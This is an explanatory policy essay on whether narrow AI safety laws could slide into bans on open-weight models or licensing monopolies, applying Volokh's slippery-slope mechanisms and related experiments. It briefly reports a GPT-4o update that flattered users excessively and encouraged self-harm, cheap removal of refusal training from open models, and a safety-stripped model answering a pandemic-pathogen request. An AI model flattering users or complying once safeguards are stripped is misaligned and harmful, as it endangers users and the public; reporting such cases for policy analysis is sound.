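# When narrow AI safety restrictions lead to broad centralization

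## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Some opponents of AI safety laws object mainly to the broader restrictions they expect to follow. A law may forbid only one kind of output, such as sexual images of real people, or require safety tests for only the few most capable AI systems. The opponents say no government can enforce even a law this narrow while anyone can download a capable AI model and run it at home. They expect that when enforcement fails, the government will either ban downloadable models or let only a few licensed companies build them. This is a slippery slope argument, meaning an argument against a first step on the ground that it makes a worse later step more likely.

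The argument is that a narrow restriction leads to broad centralization in several steps. A government adopts a narrow restriction, a rule aimed at one kind of AI output, use or dangerous capability that leaves the rest of AI alone. People get round the rule with downloaded models, which creates an enforcement gap between what the rule forbids and what the authorities can stop. Supporters of the rule press the government to close the gap, and it responds with an open-weight ban or licensing. An open-weight ban is a law that forbids, explicitly or in effect, publishing or using some or all downloadable models. Licensing requires official permission before anyone builds, releases or exports a model, and it creates a licensing monopoly if only a few firms can obtain or afford the licence. An open-weight ban and a licensing monopoly are both forms of broad centralization, in which a few licensed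 companies or the state control who may build, publish or run capable AI.

Each step from a narrow rule to broad centralization is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow rule has a 90 per cent chance of leaving a serious gap, that a serious gap has a 60 per cent chance of producing strong pressure, and that strong pressure has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a ban or a monopoly. All three steps then happen 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the case against the rule, because a country might ban open models without passing a narrow rule first. If a country without the rule has a 20 per cent chance of a ban or monopoly, and a country with the rule has a 27 per cent chance in total, the rule adds seven percentage points. A person can therefore think a ban is fairly likely and still think the narrow rule does little to cause it.

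### Why a developer cannot take back an open model

The enforcement gap comes from the way developers distribute their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set through training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists several levels of access to models. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, keep the weights to themselves. They may give outsiders no access at all, or they may let customers use the model through a chat application, send it requests from their own software, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples). An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes as files that anyone can download, run and modify. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although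 most developers withhold the training code and data, and Meta's licence includes restrictive conditions.

A developer can change or withdraw a closed model for everyone at once because every request goes to computers that the developer or a partner controls. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot change or withdraw those copies.

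Governments can also use a developer's control over access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, the order would not have affected anyone who already had them.

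Monitoring breaks down for a similar reason. The provider of a closed model can see what customers ask for, check who they are and cut them off. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer can't see how they use it. The developer can ship filters with the model, but users can delete them, and the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is cheap to undo. Lermen and colleagues undid this training in Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects this and several similar experiments.

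How much this matters depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a file down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes that as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. A rule could still work if it only needs to make some misuse rarer, but probably not if it has to keep a single skilled terrorist from getting help with a pathogen. Lawmakers also can't count on open models being too weak to matter, since the best of them trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent tests.

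### Content rules, model rules and bans by another name

A content rule is a narrow restriction on what AI systems may produce. If the rule applies to the person who makes the image or text, a prosecutor can charge that person whichever model they used. Open models still make offenders harder to find and harder to stop beforehand. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

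A model rule is a narrow restriction on building, releasing or giving access to particular AI models, and it usually applies to the developer. Such a rule can lead to centralization from the first day, without gradually expanding, if it demands something that a developer who has published weights cannot do. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, finds that policy proposals too often assume a single company that makes a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. A duty to withdraw every copy of a faulty model would be easy for such a company to meet and impossible for anyone who had posted the weights online. The same would be true of liability for any harm that any user ever did.

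The definition of an open-weight ban therefore has to include laws that never mention one. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would have barred the import of all Chinese models, including open ones, and was plainly a ban. It was harder to tell whether Anthropic wanted one when its position was debated in July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and backed mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post whose writer sides with the open camp. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company just wanted to ban everything that made them good. Who was right depends on what the test would require. A developer can examine a model before publishing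 it and act on the results, but perhaps no one could meet a requirement that a capable model stay safe after strangers have retrained it.

### Who has made the claim

An early version of the claim concerned content moderation. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that attempts to moderate even "egregiously terrible" content would start a slippery slope to demands for more censorship (Fortune, 2023). He also admitted that any platform would have to restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, which suggests he thought some restrictions could stay narrow.

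The next month Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, answered *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, an authority to enforce them, and possibly licences. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse, he reasons, is to keep people away from the model itself and give them a controlled service. He argues that this gives whoever holds the full model power over everyone else, and that a licence requirement, which he calls "a potent centralization force", keeps newcomers out. Because weights are easy to copy and gamers own the same kind of chips that AI companies use, Howard concludes that real control would mean surveillance of personal computers.

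The proposal Howard attacked already included licensing, so the centralization he feared would come from the first step, and much of his argument does not depend on a slippery slope. He also supported some narrow rules, especially for risky applications such as medicine, and wanted people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. His essay argues against regulating the development of models but gives hardly any reason to oppose regulating their use.

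Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, comes closer to the chain. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist, points out that researchers have repeatedly reached the same capability by different methods, so a rule about one method, or about models above a certain size, would only send them to another. Because all of these methods run on ordinary computers, he argues, any effective rule would have to govern what people compute at home, which makes regulating the technology "not so much a slippery slope as an abyss". This argument assumes that governments would insist on an effective rule. Governments often tolerate leaky laws, and Togelius gives no reason why they would not tolerate this one. One possible reason is that a government that believed AI posed an existential threat would find even a small leak hard to tolerate, but Togelius would not accept this because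 he sees no credible threat of that kind.

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern without relying on an enforcement gap. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that governments favour small organized groups and short-term gains, and will bend a safety law to those ends. His example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which came out of the environmental movement but now has exemptions for oil and gas and none for solar or wind farms. If he is right, a safety law could fill up with favours for established companies even if everyone obeyed it, and those favours would be the warning sign.

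The critics disagree about which narrow rules to fear most. *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a hostile reading of the same white paper in the newsletter From the New World, treats controls on AI and chip companies as destructive but concedes that they leave ordinary users alone. It considers rules on AI output worse, because that output looks just like what ordinary people write and draw.

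### The case for narrow rules

However, governments constantly pass limited rules, and most of them stay limited. US authorities have several times stopped short of restricting open models. In 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that had drawn an intense backlash for covering open models. When the Biden administration put export controls on model weights, it confined them to closed models, according to a Just Security article on software export bans. Slater reports that in 2026, open source developers found provisions in California proposals that did not fit open source development and got lawmakers to change the text without giving up the safety goals. Slater adds that this took legal and technical expertise,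 which volunteers may not always have.

In the summer of 2026, more than 250 organizations joined Nvidia and Microsoft in a letter defending open weights. At the time, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both Washington and Beijing intended to restrict such models. For the slope argument to hold, that coalition must lose, and an earlier, milder law must be part of the reason.

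On the other hand, some dangers may justify control, even broad control. A model's release is irreversible, so a mistake about a dangerous model is permanent. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he writes that safety reviews, to be effective, "must be accompanied by a ban" on the models that fail them. He thinks the authorities could enforce such a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. To the objection that only outlaws would then have the models, he replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material despite the same problem.

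Both sides can find support in MacCarthy's article and in the replies to Tabarrok's post. MacCarthy supports safety reviews and makes a serious case for control, but says openly that the reviews lead to a partial open-weight ban. Replying to Tabarrok, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, granted that regulation often misfires but argued that leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be worse. At a minimum, he wanted companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do. At most, he wanted a single United Nations project to be the only place where anyone could pursue AI as able as people. An opponent of reporting rules could fairly point to the second proposal. But Kokotajlo thought some regulation would lower the risk of totalitarianism, and Howard himself describes how data, chips and the use of AI to improve AI already concentrate the industry without legislation.

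### How to read the cases

In 1993 Sandra Starr, vice chairwoman of the Princeton Regional Health Commission in New Jersey, said there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places and that the commission only wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has catalogued the ways one legal decision can lead to another, cites both the statement and the ban in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*.

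This is a good story but weak evidence, because plenty of officials must have given the same assurance and kept it, and nobody quotes them. A list of cases in which a first step led to a second, however long, cannot show how often that happens. The list must also include the rules that never expanded and the ones that governments repealed. People can also underestimate the influence of a first step. Volokh warns in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* that once a harsher law exists, people find it easy to assume that powerful social forces made it inevitable, and so they overlook an earlier decision that may have helped bring it about.

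A broad rule can follow a narrow one without being caused by it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that the US public will refuse to act against open models until criminals use one for a costly hack or a small anthrax attack, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". If that happened in a country that already had a modest AI law, it would look like a slippery slope, even though the modest law had little to do with the ban. The law might even have delayed the ban by putting off the disaster. Similarly, under NTIA's plan, the government was to gather evidence, compare it with thresholds, and change its policy on open models when the risks had grown large enough. A restriction adopted that way would be a response to new facts, whatever rules came before it.

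Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Legal theory can describe how a first rule could lead to a second, and under what conditions, but not how often this happens. Experiments and polls can detect changes in attitudes, but their subjects are rarely legislators and the stakes are imaginary. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) adds econometric and historical work to psychological research. Historical evidence has the advantage of covering real decisions by governments. Firearms and encryption are useful examples because both raise the question of what a state does when people already have the thing it forbids. But both differ from AI, and one country's history is a single case, however many statutes it contains.

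Technical research can measure the enforcement gap and how much of it hosts and cloud providers could close, but not whether voters will care. AI laws and failed bills give the most direct evidence of how lawmakers treat open models, through the exemptions they write and the clauses they drop, but this evidence covers only a few years. Studies of licensing and compliance costs in other industries test whether a rule can leave a market to a handful of firms when no legislator voted for that outcome, which the other evidence would miss.

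## How one restriction can make a broader one more likely

People who warn about slippery slopes in politics usually need to argue only that one law makes another more likely. That is a prediction, which can be good or bad. The argument becomes a fallacy, as logic textbooks usually classify it, when it claims that the first law logically requires the second. A law against fake nude images, for example, doesn't logically commit anyone to a ban on downloadable models.

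### When the argument is sound

Volokh uses the term "slippery slope" even when the two decisions differ in kind, so it can cover an AI rule about images followed by one about publishing model weights. In his definition, other people make the later decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had already traced the fear of slippery slopes to this in his 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*, arguing that someone other than the author of a principle may have to apply it.

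Schauer and Volokh disagree about how a narrow restriction leads to a broader one. Schauer held that every slippery slope claim depends on imprecise language or on the limited understanding of the people who apply the rule later. Volokh thinks people can understand the original limit and still go beyond it because they prefer a broader restriction. Either could happen in AI policy. A law that forbids publishing "dangerous" models leaves later officials to decide what counts as dangerous. A law that covers only models trained with more than a stated amount of computation is much clearer, but a later legislature that understands it completely can still lower the threshold.

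The philosopher Douglas Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, finds Volokh's definition too thin to separate slippery slopes from ordinary warnings about bad consequences, such as the side effects listed on a bottle of pills. In his version, someone takes a first step, each step leads to another, and the sequence passes through a grey area where nobody can say exactly where to stop. Somewhere in that area the person loses control, and the sequence then continues towards a catastrophe. His model case is heroin, which a user takes at first for pleasure and later to avoid withdrawal. The user can stop at first, but can't tell in advance when they will lose that ability.

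Legislatures don't get addicted, and they can repeal any statute they have passed, so Walton's loss of control needs some translation before it fits a law. Volokh supplies one when he writes that a majority may remain able to stop the later step and no longer be willing to. The people who lose control are those who voted for the first rule and oppose the second. The first rule could not pass without them, and the second can. (Scholars have not settled the definition. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between*, reports that they still disagree about the form of the argument and about how many types there are.)

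In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that one decision can lead to another through the reasons given for it. Officials and judges have to justify what they do, and the same reasons can be applied to later cases, so "slippery slopes are slopes of arguments". They use the example of Skokie, Illinois, which tried to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating there. A federal appeals court struck down the village's ordinance against material promoting racial or religious hatred. The court was more worried about the reason for the ordinance than about the ordinance itself. If the village could forbid a march because it would inflict "psychic trauma" on Holocaust survivors, the court reasoned, a government might forbid any speech that caused anger, unrest or dispute.

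The same test works on AI laws. Suppose a legislature bans AI-made sexual images of real people because the images injure the person shown. That reason applies to whoever makes or spreads an image, and gives little ground for restricting software that could make one. If the legislature passes the identical ban because nobody should have a tool capable of making such images, its reason already covers every open image generator. How far a content rule may extend therefore depends on its justification as well as its prohibition. Rizzo and Whitman add that people judge which cases are alike by whatever theory they already hold. An orange resembles a banana because both are fruit, and a banana resembles a cigar because of its shape. Howard thinks an AI model is like a pen, but a legislator who thinks it is like a weapon will see different laws as the natural next step.

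Rizzo and Whitman also discuss three objections to slope arguments, and think these objections do not always succeed. One is that slope arguments treat future officials as automata who can't refuse a bad proposal. Schauer's point about other people answers this, because the later officials may not think the proposal is bad. Another is that nobody should be tempted by a first step with terrible results. But voters can be tempted if they don't know what other voters will do next, and they can learn this from a well-made slope argument.

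Their remaining objection has more force for AI. Warning against a later decision assumes that we can judge it better now than legislators will then, though they may know more. Volokh partly concedes this. He grants that someone who opposes the later step might still accept the earlier one if they have reason to doubt their own opposition and are fairly confident that whatever persuades other people would persuade them too. Many opponents of a ban on open models are in that position. They think current models are safe enough to publish, but would reconsider for a model that could design a pandemic virus. For them, a narrow rule that produces good evidence is partly a benefit, even if the evidence leads to a wider rule. People who would oppose a ban whatever the models could do don't get that benefit.

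### Slopes on which nobody changes their mind

Volokh says slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were well informed and had firm, simple preferences. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no police cameras on street corners, 40 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 30 per cent want cameras with it. The moderates can vote with the third group to get cameras and then with the first group to block face recognition, so they can take the first step without being forced into the second.

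Volokh calls preferences like these single-peaked, because everybody has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. The problem arises when preferences are multi-peaked, meaning that some people prefer both extremes to the middle. Money is a common reason for this, and it produces what he calls a cost-lowering slope. In his example, 20 per cent of the public want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60 per cent would also like permanent archives and face recognition. Three in ten of the people who like cameras in either form think they cost too much. If the police first ask for the full system, they get 42 per cent support and fail. If they first ask for cameras with erased tapes, they get 56 per cent and succeed. A few years later the city has already paid for the cameras, so the objection about cost disappears and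 the full system gets 60 per cent. The people who wanted only the limited cameras have helped to bring about the option they most dislike, even though nobody's view of privacy has changed.

Information can lower the cost of a broader restriction, just as equipment can. Volokh thinks gun registration could make confiscation more likely mainly by showing the police where to look and giving them legal grounds to search. Experience can also lower the cost, since officials who run a small school voucher scheme learn how to run a large one. An AI equivalent might be requiring cloud companies to record who trains large models. This could be a sensible rule, and it would make a later licensing scheme much cheaper to run.

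Fairness can also make the middle option the worst one. Some voters would prefer no school vouchers at all, but would rather give vouchers to every private school than exclude religious ones. Volokh's real-world example of an equality slope is assisted suicide in the Netherlands. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then extended this to patients whose suffering was unbearable but who were not dying, then to a person in lasting mental pain, and then to a 50-year-old woman who was suffering from the death of her two sons. At each stage, the new patient could ask why their pain counted for less. In AI policy, a company that has to screen the users of its closed model could ask why an open-weight rival doesn't have to. Legislators could respond by restricting the rival or by lifting the company's requirement.

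A middle position may also be too hard to administer. The US Supreme Court came within one vote of giving up the rule that obscenity has no constitutional protection, partly because the justices found their own test for obscenity so hard to apply. In that case the difficulty pushed towards freedom, but it can also push towards restriction. A rule against only the dangerous open models would require officials to judge every new release, and perhaps every modified copy. Officials who tired of this might come to prefer a flat limit on model size, or a ban on open models.

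### The enforcement need slope in numbers

The claim about open models depends most on what Volokh calls the enforcement need slope. His example is marijuana. Some people think banning it is slightly unwise, but once it is banned, they would much rather see harsh enforcement than watch everybody ignore the law.

An invented electorate, simpler than his, must choose among no rule on some use of AI, a light rule that people can evade with downloaded models, and a strict rule that restricts the models too.

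| Voters | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-rule voters | 35% | No rule | Strict rule | Light rule |
| Light-rule voters | 30% | Light rule | No rule | Strict rule |
| Strict-rule voters | 35% | Strict rule | Light rule | No rule |

If proposed first, the strict rule loses to no rule by 65 to 35, while the light rule beats no rule by the same margin. Once the light rule is law, the strict rule beats it by 70 to 30, because the no-rule voters must now choose between two rules and prefer the one that works. The light-rule voters end up with the strict rule, their last choice, which could not have passed without their earlier votes for the light rule.

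Whether the strict rule passes depends on the no-rule voters. If they all ranked the light rule above the strict one, the strict rule would lose by 65 to 35, and the light rule would not lead to it. The strict rule starts with 35 per cent of the vote, so it needs more than 15 of the no-rule voters' 35 points to win a majority. If changing the law takes 55 per cent, as Volokh assumes to allow for the usual obstacles, it needs 20.

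This makes the slope harder to start than it first appears. People who oppose AI rules because they love open models would rank the strict rule last, so they won't provide the votes for it. Those votes could come from people who see no need for the rule and have no stake in open models, but hate to see violators go unpunished. Companies that sell closed models might also fit, since they could prefer no rule at all but, if a rule binds them, want it to bind competitors who give their weights away.

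Volokh offers several reasons why people might respond to a leaky ban by favouring a stricter one. A ban drives out the law-abiding, so the people who carry on look worse than the old users did. If reputable hosting sites took down a class of image generators, for example, only disreputable sites would still offer them. Leaders also dislike appearing to give up, and both they and voters find it easier to say that a good idea needs more enforcement than that it was a mistake. William Howard Taft opposed Prohibition before its adoption because he thought a national ban would be hard or impossible to enforce, but once it was law he was willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it. But Prohibition is also evidence that a leaky rule can make the whole idea look foolish, since flagrant violations eventually led many Americans to favour repeal.

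The harsher option may not be under discussion when the first rule passes. Volokh compares this to a small peacekeeping mission that turns into a war when the peace fails. Legislators who would never have voted for the war then have to choose between reinforcing the troops and abandoning them.

In the invented electorate, the light rule would survive a repeal vote, because only the 35 per cent who wanted no rule would vote to repeal it. The strict rule would lose to no rule by 65 to 35, exactly as it would have at the start, and the voters could then go through the same cycle again. So the voters' preferences alone do not make the move to the strict rule permanent, but other things could. A US president who liked the strict rule could veto the repeal, and 65 per cent falls just short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override the veto. Whoever controls the agenda might never let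 repeal come to a vote. Or the no-rule voters might change sides, because the government has already paid for the enforcement or because they have got used to it.

Volokh chose the figures in his marijuana example so that repeal fails. He divides voters into six groups and requires 55 per cent for any change. A strict ban proposed at the outset gets only 50 per cent. A lightly enforced ban passes with 60 per cent, and strict enforcement then passes with 60 per cent too. A return to legal marijuana gets only 50 per cent, so the strict ban stays. The result depends on the supermajority requirement, which blocks both the initial strict ban and the later repeal.

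### Slopes that change opinions or power

Other slopes, which Volokh calls attitude-altering, work by changing what people think. His example is the debate over internet surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. About twenty years earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a telephone called. When Congress considered similar tracking of email and web browsing, most people on both sides argued about whether it resembled recording telephone numbers, and hardly anyone asked whether the Court had been right. Legislators were free to ignore the ruling, but most people assumed that recording telephone numbers was proper because it was lawful.

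Volokh thinks this can be reasonable, since someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote can sensibly guess that it is dangerous because Congress banned it. He expects the effect to be strongest when people have no firm views, the question looks complicated, and they trust whoever made the law. The first two conditions fit AI fairly well. A voter who has never thought about model weights might learn that a few models need a safety test before release and conclude that publishing weights should require permission. The third condition may not hold, because a law that looks like a deal for special interests changes fewer minds.

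People may also take several narrow laws and remember only what they have in common. Volokh thinks this happened to intellectual property. Copyright, trademark and the right of publicity each restrict speech within their own limits, but some lawyers and legislators have concluded from them that a government may turn any words or facts into property. Separate AI laws on fake nudes, election fakes and weapons advice could similarly lead people to a general belief that governments decide what models may do.

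Experience with the first rule can also mislead. If crime was already falling when a gun law passed, people may credit the law and ask for stricter ones. They would likewise credit an AI safety law followed by a year with few incidents, whether or not the law was responsible. A first restriction also changes which policies seem moderate. In an experiment that Volokh cites, half the subjects chose a midlevel camera over a cheap one, but 72 per cent chose it when the experimenters added an expensive third camera. Similarly, after a modest AI law passes, a tougher one could become the middle option.

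Small changes can also add up because few people pay attention to them, which Volokh calls small change tolerance. Voters have little time, journalists don't want to cover yet another amendment to a law, and people who object to a tiny step look unreasonable. An agency that lowered a compute threshold a little every year might never face serious opposition. Amendments that supporters present as closing a loophole might also avoid it, because small change tolerance combines with enforcement need.

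In a political power slope, one law changes how many people would oppose the next. Volokh supposes that half the public own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban has 47.5 per cent support and fails. A costly training requirement then discourages new buyers, and over the years owners fall to 40 per cent of the public. Support for the ban rises to 53 per cent, although neither owners nor non-owners have changed their opinions. This may be the most worrying mechanism for people who care about open models. If a narrow rule made publishing weights so expensive that some developers stopped, fewer people would use open models and fewer would defend them. Conversely, a law that protected open models could increase the number of people with a reason to keep that protection.

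Political momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. Legislators don't know exactly how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they guess from who won last time. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a handgun bill, in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. If a first AI law passed over the objections of the largest technology companies, legislators would have reason to think those companies could be beaten again. Some legislators presumably concluded the opposite from Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047.

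Volokh's numbers are hypothetical. He originally planned to use case studies of real slippery slopes but dropped the plan because it is so hard to prove that one law caused another.

### An argument against every rule?

With this many mechanisms, someone looking for a slippery slope will find one under almost any law. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises this objection about AI in *In Support of SB 1047* (2024). He had just finished two years at OpenAI and was defending the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, which he thought did remarkably little. It required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to notify the state and submit a safety plan, and it clarified that careless developers could be sued over a catastrophe. The only good reason he could imagine for the fierce opposition was a belief that the bill was "a stalking horse", and that people worried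 about AI catastrophes would kill the industry once they had influence over policy. He replied that the same argument would work against any AI regulation, and that anyone who accepted it must either deny that powerful AI is risky or oppose government intervention in principle.

Philosophers have made a more general version of this complaint. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), David Enoch points out that these arguments rely on people being bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, and by that reasoning they should avoid all of them. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Hugh LaFollette grants that some of these arguments are cogent but thinks they sway people too easily, because they sound suggestive even when the details are vague or missing.

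Aaronson is right that the bare argument, that one restriction could lead to a broader one, applies to every rule. Volokh accepts this when he says that police departments could lead to a police state and that we should have them anyway. But the argument can be much stronger against some rules than others, so Aaronson's objection defeats only the version that gives no details about how one restriction would lead to another.

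Commenters under his post also argued about the bill itself, as well as what it might lead to. Nick Moran complained that it made developers answer for modified versions of their models, and so effectively outlawed publishing the weights of any model it covered. Aaronson replied with the case of a developer who knows that a model could start a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes it although anyone can undo the training. He wrote that stopping that release was "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". Another commenter supported the bill despite its flaws so that the next version could build on it, which is what an opponent worried about a slippery slope would have feared.

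Five questions help to separate a serious slope argument from a vague one.

1. Is there a visible enforcement gap? People have to break the rule, and the public has to notice. A rule that fails quietly creates little demand for a harsher one.

2. Would a broader rule close the gap? If not, its supporters lose their best argument. A ban on publishing weights would do nothing about the copies people already have, though it could keep later and more capable models from joining them. Governments do sometimes adopt harsher rules that don't work, so a "no" here is reassuring without being decisive.

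3. Does a pivotal group prefer the broader rule to a leaky one? These are the 15 points out of 35 in the invented electorate. It isn't enough that some activists want the broader rule, because they wanted it before. The group that matters opposed the broader rule when there was no rule at all and would accept it now.

4. Is there a legal barrier or organized opposition? A constitutional right, a statute or a court ruling may block the later step, and an industry or a mass of users may fight it. It is worth checking which way the law pushes. If a court strikes down a narrow rule for treating similar people differently, the legislature may replace it with a rule that covers everybody.

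5. Is extension easier than repeal? It is if an agency can widen the rule by redefining a term while only the legislature can withdraw it. It is also easier if officials, contractors or licensed companies come to depend on the rule. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it removes some of this advantage.

Volokh once overlooked these points himself. In 2001 he published an article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and sunglasses so that the photograph wouldn't prove who was driving. A law that made the car's owner liable, whoever was driving, would close that gap, and people who had thought such a law unfair might accept it once they saw drivers avoiding tickets. To prevent this, Volokh suggests a bargain in which the law that permits the cameras also rules out owner liability. He doesn't mind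 owner liability himself, so this slope gives him no reason to oppose the cameras. A slippery slope, however likely, is an argument against the first step only for people who dislike where it ends.

The questions fit the enforcement need slope best. A "no" to the first doesn't rule out a slope, because even a rule that everybody obeys can shrink the community of open-model users or give one side momentum. Answering the questions does shift the burden of proof, which may be as much as one can ask. Van der Burg (1993), in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, quotes an earlier book of Walton's as saying that a slippery slope argument can be a reasonable way to shift the burden of proof in a discussion. If an opponent of a content rule can point to the gap and to the voters who would switch, the rule's supporters owe them an answer.

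### What it costs to refuse the first step

Fear of the slope can defeat a rule that most voters want, even when the fear is justified. If the light-rule voters in the invented electorate foresee that the light rule will lead to the strict one, they will realize that they are choosing between no rule and the strict rule. They prefer no rule, so they vote against the light rule, and it fails by 65 to 35, even though 65 per cent of voters would rather have the light rule than nothing. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. It gives people who want modest AI laws a reason to take the slope seriously even if they do not believe in it, because they may lose the votes of people who do.

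Some people oppose a modest rule because the group proposing it wants a total ban. Volokh thinks this can be rational for voters with little time, but that it can also harm a debate, because everybody starts discussing motives. This approach would be crude in AI policy. A voter who distrusted Kokotajlo because of his United Nations project would also reject the reporting duties he supports, which many defenders of open models could happily accept. Refusal can also bring on the broader restriction it was meant to prevent, if the public comes to see the opponents as merely obstinate.

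A barrier against the strict rule works better. If a court had ruled it out, the light-rule voters could safely support the light one, which would pass by 65 to 35 and stay, since only 35 per cent would vote to repeal it. This is why Volokh argues that constitutional rights can make regulation easier as well as harder. A secure right to own guns would let some gun owners stop worrying about confiscation and consider a modest control on its merits. An AI law could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could punish the makers of fake nude images while stating that publishing weights is no offence, or require safety tests while guaranteeing the right to publish any model that passes. Volokh also suggests giving each side something in one bill, so that neither looks unbeatable. Rizzo and Whitman list arbitrary stopping rules, supermajority requirements and constitutional constraints among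 the ways to cope with a slippery slope.

None of these is a guarantee. A legislature can't bind its successors with an ordinary statute, so a promise in the text of a law has only moral and political weight. Constitutional limits can fail too. The framers of the US Constitution offered its checks and balances as proof that the federal government would stay small, but Volokh concludes that they probably slowed its growth without preventing it. A barrier can also be too strong. If open models did become as dangerous as some people fear, we would regret a rule that made banning them impossible.

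Rizzo and Whitman observe that a persuasive slippery slope argument may prevent the slide it predicts, so a country that never adopted broader restrictions may owe that partly to the people who warned about them. But a warning can also make the broader restriction more likely. When opponents of a content rule insist that only a ban on open models could enforce it, they suggest to the rule's supporters what to ask for next. Some people who focus on the long-term trend come to see its endpoint as the only consistent position, and they grow impatient with anyone who stops halfway, even when they would prefer to stop there themselves. But a legislator who punishes the makers of fake nudes and leaves open models alone is inconsistent only if the law was meant to stop every such image.

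## Experiments and polls on slippery slopes

The voters in Volokh's examples and in the table above are invented, but psychologists have tested parts of the theory on real people, mostly students. The best-studied part is the idea that accepting one case changes which other cases look acceptable.

### Does accepting one case widen the category?

In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) told psychology students at Cardiff University a story in which the government forbids building on any site in Finland with an "unusually high number" of large animal species, without defining that number. The students learned that sites with 114 and 149 species had not qualified for protection, while sites with 224 and 259 had. One group then heard that a site with 194 species had also qualified, and another group heard the same about a site with 218. Both groups then decided whether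 a new site with 179 species qualified. In the first group, 11 of 15 students said it did, compared with none of 15 in the second.

Thirty other students rated a slippery slope argument about the same land, in which a housing association did not much mind the government protecting the first site but warned that the site with 179 species would be next. Students found the warning more convincing when the first site had 194 species, the case where other students really did slide, than when it had 218 (average ratings of 4 and 2.6).

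The groups were tiny, but a split of 11 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance, though its meaning is less clear. The new site's 179 was closer to 194 than to 149, so the site looked more like a success than a failure. With 218 in place of 194, the nearest example was a failure. The students had only examples to go on, and they made a sensible guess about where the government drew the line. If the law had said "200 species", they would not have had to guess. This supports Schauer's view that vague language makes slopes slippery.

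*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports later experiments in which people again rated these arguments as stronger when the two ends of the slope were alike. People who were more confident in their judgements about which things belonged together also found the argument stronger, and the size of this difference depended on how similar the two ends were.

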